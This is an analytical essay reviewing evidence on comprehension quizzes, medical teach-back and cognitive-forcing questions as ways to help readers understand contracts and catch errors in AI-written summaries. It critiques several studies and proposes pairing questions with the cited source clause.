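Readers who know in advance which clauses a quiz covers may study those and skip the rest. In the British experiment with a mobile phone contract, a table of key points improved scores on the terms it covered and lowered scores on the others, and a quiz could have the same effect. A quiz on the important clauses would also fail to help a tenant with an unusual problem, such as one who has a piano and needs to know about the noise clause.

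### Quizzes and teach-back in medical consent

Comprehension quizzes have been studied most in medicine. Before someone joins a clinical trial or has an operation, staff must explain the risks, benefits and alternatives and get the person's consent. Many people consent without understanding all of this, though estimates vary. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier review in which only 44% of participants understood that they could withdraw from a study. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and found that 75.8% understood this. The gap is so wide that the way researchers test understanding probably affects the results a great deal.

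In a test-and-feedback design, people answer questions about the consent information and then learn which answers were wrong. Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent in randomised trials, and only three used this design. In one, which involved 100 older volunteers, one group had to retake a quiz up to three times if they made any mistakes. That group scored 89% on understanding, compared with 69% for the control group. If the final test repeated the quiz questions, part of that gain may come from remembering particular answers.

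The other two attempts were part of one small trial with psychiatric patients. Staff asked scripted questions as they went through the consent information. One group heard each answer straight away, and the other tried to answer first. The two groups scored 68% and 67%, compared with 57% without the questions. The comparisons included 24 and 32 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

Nishimura and colleagues explain that better evidence is scarce because most quiz studies retest only the people who fail the first test, so there is no randomized comparison. Someone who fails through bad luck will probably do better next time without having learned anything, which makes the quiz look more effective than it is.

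Other methods have more evidence than quizzes, whose trials didn't report enough data for a pooled estimate. In pooled trials, simplified consent forms improved understanding by 1.73 standard deviations, but by only 0.57 when people were really deciding whether to join a study. For longer discussions with staff, the paper's abstract reports an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations, while its results section reports 1.03.

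*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes teach-back, which replaces the quiz with a conversation. The clinician explains something, then says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly" and asks the patient to put it in their own words. If the patient has misunderstood, the clinician explains it differently and asks again, as many times as necessary. The opening remark presents the exercise as a check on the clinician's explanation, so that patients feel less embarrassed about getting it wrong.

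An open-ended answer can reveal a misunderstanding that the quiz writer didn't anticipate. For example, a patient who says "so they'll take the stitches out and I can drive home" reveals two beliefs that a multiple-choice quiz on surgical risks might not test.

But teach-back also has an answer key, which is the clinician's knowledge. A tenant could ask a chatbot to test them the same way on a lease summary. If the lease says three months but the chatbot relies on its own summary, which says two, it will accept "two" and correct a tenant who says "three".

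The gains in surgery vary widely. In a trial by Fink and colleagues (2010) with 575 patients, a program prompted clinicians to use teach-back just before the patient signed the consent form. These patients got 71.4% of comprehension questions right, compared with 68.2% for the control group. The test had at most 26 questions, so the difference was less than one question.

Kesänen and colleagues (2016) found a much larger effect among 100 patients awaiting spinal surgery. One group took a 27-item true-or-false test, received the corrected answers, and then discussed the subject with a nurse by telephone. On admission to hospital, they got 21.6 of the 27 items right, compared with 15.4 for patients who had the usual preparation. The call may have mattered as much as the test, and patients may have learned the answers to particular items.

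Seely and colleagues also cite a review in which interactive methods, especially those with feedback or teach-back, seemed to work best. Spoken feedback or teach-back significantly improved comprehension in all three trials that tested it, compared with 6 of 14 trials for written material. However, three trials is very few, and nearly half of the review's studies had a high risk of bias.

Seely and colleagues describe a study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. A quiz built into software would at least be given every time.

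### Whether the understanding lasts and changes decisions

A tenant may need to remember the notice period two years after signing, so a quiz that improves knowledge only for an afternoon has limited value. Most of the evidence covers only the short term. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, reports positive results in 95% of studies, but most of the studies measured learning immediately afterwards.

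In studies that tested people again later, the benefit lasted to different degrees. Kesänen's patients kept nearly all of their advantage, answering 20.3 items correctly after six months, compared with 14.6 for the control group. In a trial by Gordon and colleagues (2017), 288 people considering a kidney transplant received the usual education, either alone or with a tablet program that they used for about 47 minutes. People using the program had to answer test questions correctly between chapters to continue. They initially got 6.8 more of the 31 questions right than the other group, but only 3.2 more at the later test. Siu and colleagues (2015) built quiz questions into a six-minute program about sinus surgery. Patients who used it recalled 4.9 risks at first, compared with 3.5 for the others. At the later test they recalled 3.2, compared with 2.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

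Tenants can look up the notice period again if they remember that it matters and where to find it. The more lasting benefit of a quiz may be knowing that the lease has a penalty for leaving early, even after forgetting the amount.

The effect on decisions is less clear. Only some of the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed were recruiting for a real medical study and tracked enrolment in it. In all but one of those, efforts to improve consent left enrolment unchanged or increased it. People who understood the study better may still have wanted to join, or they may have decided mainly on other grounds, such as trust in their doctor. Enrolment figures can't separate these explanations, because what people learned could have led some to join and others to decline without changing the total.

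The evidence on health outcomes is also mixed. Seely and colleagues describe two studies of heart-failure patients in which teach-back improved knowledge or retention but was not linked to fewer readmissions. A later meta-analysis that they cite found 45% fewer readmissions within 30 days among patients who had teach-back at discharge, but it included few trials, with a high risk of selection bias.

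### AI-written consent information with a quiz

In the medical trials above, people wrote the information, and the tests measured how much of it patients had taken in. None of these trials gave patients a false statement to see whether the quiz would expose it. A quiz on an AI summary needs to expose errors as well as teach the content, and evidence that it teaches the content doesn't show that it exposes errors.

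Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials and wrote multiple-choice questions to check patients' understanding. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review, gives results from what seems to be the same study. More than 80% of the people surveyed said they understood the trial better after reading the summary.

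That is weak evidence of better understanding, because people were rating themselves. Users of TermSight also rated it highly but scored no better on comprehension questions. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they did on a test.

The questions were mostly sound, and agreement with human annotations exceeded 85%. But if 85% of the answers in the key are correct and mistakes are independent, only 44% of five-question quizzes will have a fully correct key. In the other 56%, a reader who understood everything would lose at least one mark. This is a pessimistic estimate, because some disagreements may have been the annotators' mistakes. According to the review, errors appeared when GPT-4 elaborated beyond the source text, which is a problem for a quiz meant to catch unsupported additions.

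Expert approval of a text doesn't make it a safe source for a quiz's answer key either. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, a study at a Beijing hospital, DeepSeek-V4-pro and physicians each produced consent information for 70 patients. Specialists who didn't know the source gave the AI texts a median quality score of 60 and the physicians' texts 50, but 27.1% of the AI texts contained hallucinations, compared with none of the physicians'. The model worked from case notes instead of summarising a long document, so this hallucination rate may not apply to summaries. Still, if the answer key had come from the higher-rated texts, patients would sometimes have been marked wrong for not accepting false information.

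There is still little randomised evidence on AI in informed consent. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025, three of them randomised trials. The main trial results it reports include better comprehension of risks, lower anxiety, greater satisfaction and shorter consultations. A quiz could produce all of these improvements even if its answer key came from a faulty summary.

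### A mandatory quiz for online terms

In a master's thesis in law, *Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms*, Falcão (2024) proposes making quizzes compulsory across the European Union. The proposal would amend Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online services to write their terms in clear and user-friendly language. Falcão argues that companies can comply with this rule without anyone understanding the terms. There is a precedent in EU investment rules, which already require firms to assess whether ordinary customers have the knowledge and experience to understand the risks of complex products.

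Under the amendment, users would answer five to ten multiple-choice questions before a service could obtain their consent. The questions would cover at least content moderation and users' rights and obligations. The service would show the correct answer after each response. It would also have to keep anonymised records of completed quizzes to show that it had complied.

The thesis is inconsistent about whether users have to pass the quiz. Its abstract says people must answer correctly before their consent counts, but the amendment requires them only to finish, whatever their score. The difference matters because a pass mark would shut out some people who could otherwise click through.

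The British experiment with the T-shirt shop gives a rough idea of how many people a pass mark could exclude. People with the full terms on the page got 54% of the questions right. At that rate, someone answering five independent questions would have about a 24% chance of getting at least four right. People would probably read more carefully if they needed to pass, but those who still failed would disproportionately be people who read slowly, have a disability that makes the quiz harder, or are using their second language. Falcão acknowledges the risk for people with low digital literacy or accessibility needs.

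A pass mark would do little to stop determined guessers if they could try again. With four options per question, the chance of getting at least four of five right by guessing is only 1.6%. But the service shows them the answers after the first attempt, so they could get full marks from memory if the second attempt used the same questions. Fresh questions would prevent this, but would also make more work for people who made an honest mistake.

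The time spent on quizzes would also add up. Falcão cites an estimate by the researcher Jonathan Obar that the average internet user encounters more than 1,400 sets of terms a year. At 20 seconds a question, five-question quizzes on all of them would take about 39 hours a year, and ten-question quizzes would take 78. Article 14 wouldn't cover all of those agreements, so the real total would be lower. Still, Falcão worries that tired users would answer mechanically, as they already do with consent boxes. He concludes that a short quiz on essential clauses would be worth the burden, partly because it would push companies to write terms people can understand.

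Another objection is that companies could use quiz results as misleading evidence of informed consent. Falcão counts reduced legal exposure as a benefit for companies and cites a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required a company to demonstrate that its customers had received clear information about the use of their data. A completed quiz could help a company meet that requirement. But under the amendment, a user could get every question wrong and still produce a record of completion, which the company could later present as proof of informed consent. Anonymised records wouldn't show what any particular user knew, though a company could choose to keep more. The user might end up worse off than with an ordinary checkbox, because a completed quiz is easier to mistake for evidence of understanding.

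Companies would also write their own quizzes. Beyond the required subjects, a company could ask about its mild terms and leave out the harsh ones, as it could with a summary. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing the questions or specifying which clauses the quizzes must cover.

Falcão tested a comprehension quiz on Instagram's terms. Falcão had ChatGPT write ten questions from the full text, then refined them over two or three rounds, all in less than an hour. One group saw the ordinary terms and another learned them through the quiz. In the quiz group, 94.7% knew where business users must resolve disputes, compared with 27.3% of those who saw the ordinary terms.

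The experiment can't support much of a conclusion. According to the thesis, the quiz group had eight people, but 94.7% isn't a possible share of eight. It fits 18 out of 19, and the group's other percentages also fit 19 people. Both groups took a test on the same ten questions that the quiz format was built around, so the quiz group may have just remembered the answers. Falcão cites a larger body of research on how answering questions aids memory, which makes some benefit plausible, but people can remember ten answers without understanding a contract.

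### Passing with an AI's help

A tenant who uses AI to avoid reading a lease can also use it to answer the quiz. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied AI use among 250 people who were paid to answer an online survey about drones. The survey had a multiple-choice comprehension question after an explanatory paragraph. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them.

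Yet 67.4% of the participants who seemed to be using AI answered this question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest. The researchers identified AI users mainly by whether they pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. Xu and Malkin suggest that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. They could continue after a wrong answer, so they had little reason to ask the AI for help with this question, but a quiz that blocked them from signing would give them a reason.

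The published rates also imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks that had data quality problems long before chatbots. Most of the other participants came from Prolific, a website aimed at academic research. The suspected AI users' lower score may therefore have more to do with careless participants on Mechanical Turk than with AI use.

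When the researchers blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, by their estimate, and 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

If a tenant gives the quiz to a chatbot and the chatbot relies on its own summary, it will answer "two months". That won't match an answer key based on the lease, so the quiz will expose the error even though the tenant did none of the work. If the chatbot goes back to the lease and reads it correctly, it will answer "three months" and the tenant will pass. But the tenant may not notice that this answer contradicts the summary, and may go on believing that two months is enough.

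A quiz could forbid AI help, but people who have just relied on AI may be less willing or able to do the work themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. For the reading experiment, the researchers recruited 201 people and analysed results from 168. One group answered five reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone.

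People who had used AI help got 76% of these last questions right, while those who had worked alone throughout got 89% right. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the group that worked alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. Skipping could account for up to about half of the difference in correct answers.

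This result makes quiz scores harder to interpret. A tenant who fails after relying on a summary may have believed an error in it, or may just not have felt like reading the question. The result doesn't show that ten minutes with a chatbot damages people's reading, though. The group without AI had practised on five more questions by themselves, which could explain part of the gap. Pay also didn't depend on the answers, so people lost nothing by giving up. A tenant who wants the flat would probably try harder.

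A quiz might work better if it required less memory and effort. It could display the notice clause and ask, "How much notice does this clause require?" The tenant would have to read the clause to answer, which most people don't do when it is behind an optional link. Feedback could then correct misreadings like those common among people who read insurance clauses in the survey by Schwarcz and colleagues. If each clause took a minute, five would cost the tenant $2.50 at the earlier rate of $30 an hour. The tool should also show the summary's statement beside the clause. Otherwise, a tenant could correctly answer "three months" without noticing that the summary's figure was two.

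## Questions that make readers examine the AI's work

A content quiz asks the tenant what the lease requires, but a tool can also ask about the summary itself, such as what the AI assumed when it gave a notice period of two months. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about an AI's output before they can accept it. The questions usually have no answer key, so the tool can't mark a careful reader wrong because of a false summary, but it also can't alert readers to errors they have missed.

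The idea of a forcing design comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can make doctors reconsider their first diagnosis. Psychologists often distinguish quick judgement by rules of thumb from slow, effortful analysis, which people mostly avoid. "The chatbot is usually right" is a rule of thumb, and a forcing design is meant to interrupt it. The table lists five forms with an example of each.

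| Form | What the tenant would do |
|---|---|
| Answering first | Write down a notice period before seeing the one in the summary |
| Waiting | Wait thirty seconds for the summary to appear |
| Asking to see the output | Click a button to get the summary |
| Naming an assumption | Say what the AI took for granted, such as that the first year of the lease is over |
| Predicting a change | Pick the most important statement and work out what would follow if it were wrong |

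### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing from medicine into the design of AI tools. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and missed it in the rest.

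Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering, waiting thirty seconds or clicking a button. The next table covers people's choices of which ingredient to remove in the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |
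| Made a different mistake | | 27% | 26% |

Forcing lowered overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. For the full decision, including the replacement, people followed the wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forcing didn't make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right for three quarters of the meals, people agreed with its correct suggestions an estimated 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Discrimination was therefore about 19 points with forcing and 8 points without. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing did more than make people suspicious of everything.

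The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

People rated the designs with forcing slightly lower on average than those without it. On five-point scales, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. These differences are smaller than a reader would expect from the abstract's statement that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The stronger evidence for that statement is that ratings of trust and preference were lower where people did better on cases the AI got wrong. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between people, since those who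 distrust an AI are more likely to notice its mistakes.

### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. They concluded that forcing helped the higher scorers more. When the AI was wrong, this group made the best full decision 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. The lower scorers did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

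The two groups gained about equally for the ingredient alone. The share who chose correctly rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant gain in one but not the other doesn't show that the gains differed.

Other evidence is mixed. Cau and Spano studied AI explanations in loan decisions and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people low in need for cognition. If forcing is less effective for readers who dislike effort, it may help least the people who are most likely to use a summary to avoid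 reading.

### Asking about assumptions and consequences

A long text written by an AI can go wrong in many ways, unlike a choice of meal with one best answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on longer work. They gave 214 people in the UK and US five writing tasks, including a summary of a news article and a revision of council meeting minutes. For each task, people saw the source material, an AI's plan in several steps, and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the five plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft: one left out an essential step, one had a wrong step, and one had irrelevant steps.

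Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready the work was to use. They then took one, both or neither of two quizzes, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

- The assumptions quiz asked people to select a step in the plan and choose what the AI had assumed in proposing it.
- The what-if quiz asked for the most critical step in the plan and what would happen if that step failed or changed.

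Neither quiz had right or wrong answers. The researchers compared each person's feedback with the planted errors. They counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions quiz and highest with the what-if quiz. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text of the results section contains no percentages, but for groups of this size, that effect means a difference of at most about 20 percentage points. The test also seems to have treated the 285 pieces of feedback from these 95 people as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

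No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions quiz and no quiz. The main results show only that the assumptions quiz did better than the what-if quiz, although the abstract says that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". Part of the difference between the two quizzes could be due to the what-if quiz increasing overreliance.

An appendix that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks contradicts the main results in two ways. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for people with no quiz, and it shows people doing better on the faulty drafts rather than worse. The most likely explanation is that someone reversed the coding, so that 33% is the share of wrong judgements. If so, the assumptions group was right 67% of the time and the group without a quiz 48%, which would be a real benefit. But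 the appendix gives two incompatible p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it doesn't establish whether the quiz helped.

Taking both quizzes didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with taking either one or neither, but people rated the combination significantly more helpful than either quiz alone. Users found the what-if quiz more helpful than the assumptions quiz, according to the abstract, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions quiz and four the what-if quiz.

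Mental load for the tasks as a whole didn't differ significantly between the four groups, but people found the assumptions quiz less demanding than the two quizzes together. One interviewee called the what-if quiz "more mental work than I expected".

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that looking for assumptions suits this kind of review better than imagining alternatives, because the assumptions are already in the plan. A simpler explanation may be that the assumptions quiz gave people specific ideas about what might be wrong, and these helped more than the type of thinking. GPT-4o wrote the quiz's options for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions came from a template. A summary tool that used such a quiz would depend on a model to list the assumption that matters.

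### Explaining an answer back

A chatbot can also ask people to explain its answer in their own words. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested this with 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them students. Each person used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

The standard chatbot gave complete answers. A second chatbot asked people to explain what they had understood after each answer, then corrected them. The researchers call these future-self explanations. A third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and a fourth gave hints instead of solutions. Participants rated their own understanding, and a researcher graded their written answers.

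People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when graded. Those who explained the answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. Converting both measures to a scale from 0% to 100% gives a gap between perceived and graded understanding of about 28 points with the standard chatbot and 4 points with future-self explanations. The conversion is crude, because a rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 75%, but someone who gives that rating doesn't necessarily expect 75% of the marks.

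Guided hints produced the largest gain. On the puzzle, people with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than people with the standard chatbot, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. This was the only improvement in grades that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither mental workload nor trust differed significantly between the chatbots.

The questions may account for only part of the benefit. The three redesigned chatbots also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and, unlike it, could produce summaries and quizzes.

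The experiment also measured learning, not whether participants rejected false statements. As with teach-back, a chatbot that has misread the notice clause will accept the same mistake from the tenant.

### Withholding part of an explanation

Some designs make people think by leaving out information they must work out themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which people received an AI's solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong solutions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

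People can check an explanation of a path by adding up the distances in front of them, and can compare a correction with the sentence. In the CSIRO experiment, where AI explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, the group given explanations had no article to check them against. That difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account, based on five studies with 731 people. Overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations have failed in some experiments because they didn't make the AI's answers easy enough to check. If so, withholding information can backfire, because readers have more reason to accept an answer unchecked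 when checking it takes more work.

### Readers who don't have the document

Nearly everyone in these experiments could look at the photograph, the council minutes, the coin puzzle or the sentence with the spelling mistake, as well as the AI's answer. A tenant with only a summary has nothing else to look at, so the five forms of forcing are much less useful.

If the tool asks a tenant who has not read the lease to answer first, they can only guess the notice period. A tenant who guesses one month and then sees two in the summary still can't tell whether the summary is right. Guessing first could even cause harm if the lease has an unusual term, because the tenant might reject a correct statement that doesn't match what they expected. A thirty-second wait gives the tenant time to think but no information for judging the summary. Requiring a click to reveal the summary will hardly slow anyone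 down, because they came to read it.

Asking readers what the AI assumed is more promising because they know things about themselves that the AI may not. If a homeowner reads "The policy covers water damage" and has to say what kind of water damage the AI assumed, they may think of the river next to the house. They still won't know whether the policy excludes floods, but they will know to look it up. What-if questions can also help readers see which statements are worth checking. For example, asking what would happen if the notice period were wrong makes the tenant think about the extra rent.

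Making readers more doubtful does little good unless they can also tell which statements are wrong. Suppose 2% of statements are wrong, and a question makes readers reject an extra tenth of all statements at random. For every hundred statements, they would on average catch 0.2 more errors and reject 9.8 more correct statements, or 49 correct statements for each error.

Questions can send people back to the source, though. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, people often returned to the source while answering either quiz, including people who had paid it little attention before. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions quiz led them back to a step in the plan, and they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

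Having the source doesn't by itself prevent overreliance. People given the what-if quiz had the same source material as the other three groups, yet they overrelied on the AI the most. A tenant with a forty-page lease, for example, would also need help finding the right clause.

### Pairing a question with a passage

A cited passage can supply what the question lacks. For the notice period, a tool could work as follows:

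1. It shows the notice clause but hides the summary's statement.
2. The tenant writes down how much notice the clause requires.
3. The tool reveals the statement, "You must give two months' notice", beside the clause and the tenant's answer.
4. The tenant chooses "They agree", "They conflict" or "I can't tell from this clause". The last choice opens the lease at the clause.

Here the tenant answers before seeing the AI's answer, but with the clause to read. This gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's, much as a radiologist has their own opinion of a scan. Because they read the clause before seeing "two months", they are also less likely to look only for words that confirm it. Some of CSIRO's participants may have rejected correct statements just because they were unsure, and the third choice in the last step gives an unsure tenant another option.

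An assumptions question can help readers find errors that the first passage doesn't reveal. If the model searches for exceptions and finds the flood exclusion on page 19, the tool can show it beside the statement about water damage and ask, "Could this apply to your home?" The homeowner can then supply the fact about the river. If the search misses the exclusion, a broader question, such as "What could cause water damage where you live?", might still prompt the homeowner to look for it.

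Readers can still misunderstand the clause, as many did in the survey by Schwarcz and colleagues. If they misread it in the second step, their answer could conflict with a correct summary, and they might trust their own answer more because they wrote it down. Opening the surrounding text whenever the two answers conflict would give them a chance to notice the line they missed.

The CSIRO experiment comes close to testing a simple version of this pairing. People who had the passages caught about 81% of the errors. But every participant had to judge whether each answer was right, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that question from the effect of the passage. Participants also didn't have to answer from the passage themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

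Buçinca and colleagues point out that some experimental tasks are themselves a strong kind of forcing, because they make people study an AI's output more closely than they would when using it to make a decision. This applies to many experiments on summaries, since asking "Is this statement correct?" already interrupts ordinary reading. The 81% may therefore be closer to what a good pairing could achieve than to the baseline it would improve on.

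The improvement over ordinary reading could still be large. By the earlier estimate, readers who open passages for one statement in ten catch about 8% of errors. If a compulsory question led them to open passages for six in ten, and they read as carefully as CSIRO's participants, they would catch about 49%.

Researchers could test the pairing directly by planting errors in summaries and randomly giving people no support, a question, a passage, or both. To show that adding the question helps, the group with both would need to catch more errors than the group with only a passage, without rejecting many more correct statements. Researchers could also show the passage before the summary's statement to some people and after it to others, to see whether the order matters.

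### Dislike of extra steps

People often skip questions when they can. In the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues, the chatbot that offered counterarguments showed about 2.5 short quizzes per task, and people answered about 0.8 per task, even with a researcher watching their screens. The researchers note that making the questions optional may have kept frustration down, but it also let people avoid the thinking the design was meant to produce. Two people who were asked to explain answers back weren't sure whether the request was compulsory or just part of the chatbot's answer.

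Compulsory questions can make people stop using the tool. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that in consumer applications and routine decisions, "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". He thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept more of these demands because more is at stake. This is his opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the ordinary tenant's situation, because a free chatbot will summarise the lease without asking anything.

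Losing users reduces the benefit of a design but needn't cancel it. If half the users of a tool that catches 49% of errors left for one that catches 8%, the average across all of them would be about 28%. The bigger problem is that people who dislike effort are probably more likely to leave, and they may also be less likely to check statements on their own.

### When answering becomes a habit

Even people who stay may stop thinking about the questions. Someone who sees "Does this clause support the summary?" for the fiftieth time may click "They agree" without reading, as people do with cookie notices.

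The experiments above were too short to show how quickly this would happen. Buçinca's participants took about 15 minutes, Ghosh's about an hour and Eleftheriou's at most 40 minutes, apart from interviews, and none of them came back weeks later to use the same tool. They also had unusually good reasons to stay alert, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of Buçinca's meals and three of Ghosh's five tasks. If 2% of the statements in a summary are wrong, a reader will answer fifty questions for each error on average.

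A tool can slow this down by asking questions less often. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. In the earlier lease example, asking about only the two $1,000 points would take about two minutes. The tool could add a question where its factuality score was low or the search had found a possible exception.

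A lease tool could also ask some people more questions than others. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that used test questions to estimate how much each person relied on the AI, then intervened more with those who relied on it heavily. A lease tool might occasionally show a deliberately false statement, check whether the tenant rejected it, and correct it immediately. This would give readers some practice at finding errors, but a tenant who remembered the false statement and forgot the correction would be worse off.

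Asking readers about only some statements also has a drawback, because they may assume that the tool has checked the rest. The tool would need to make clear that nobody has checked those statements.
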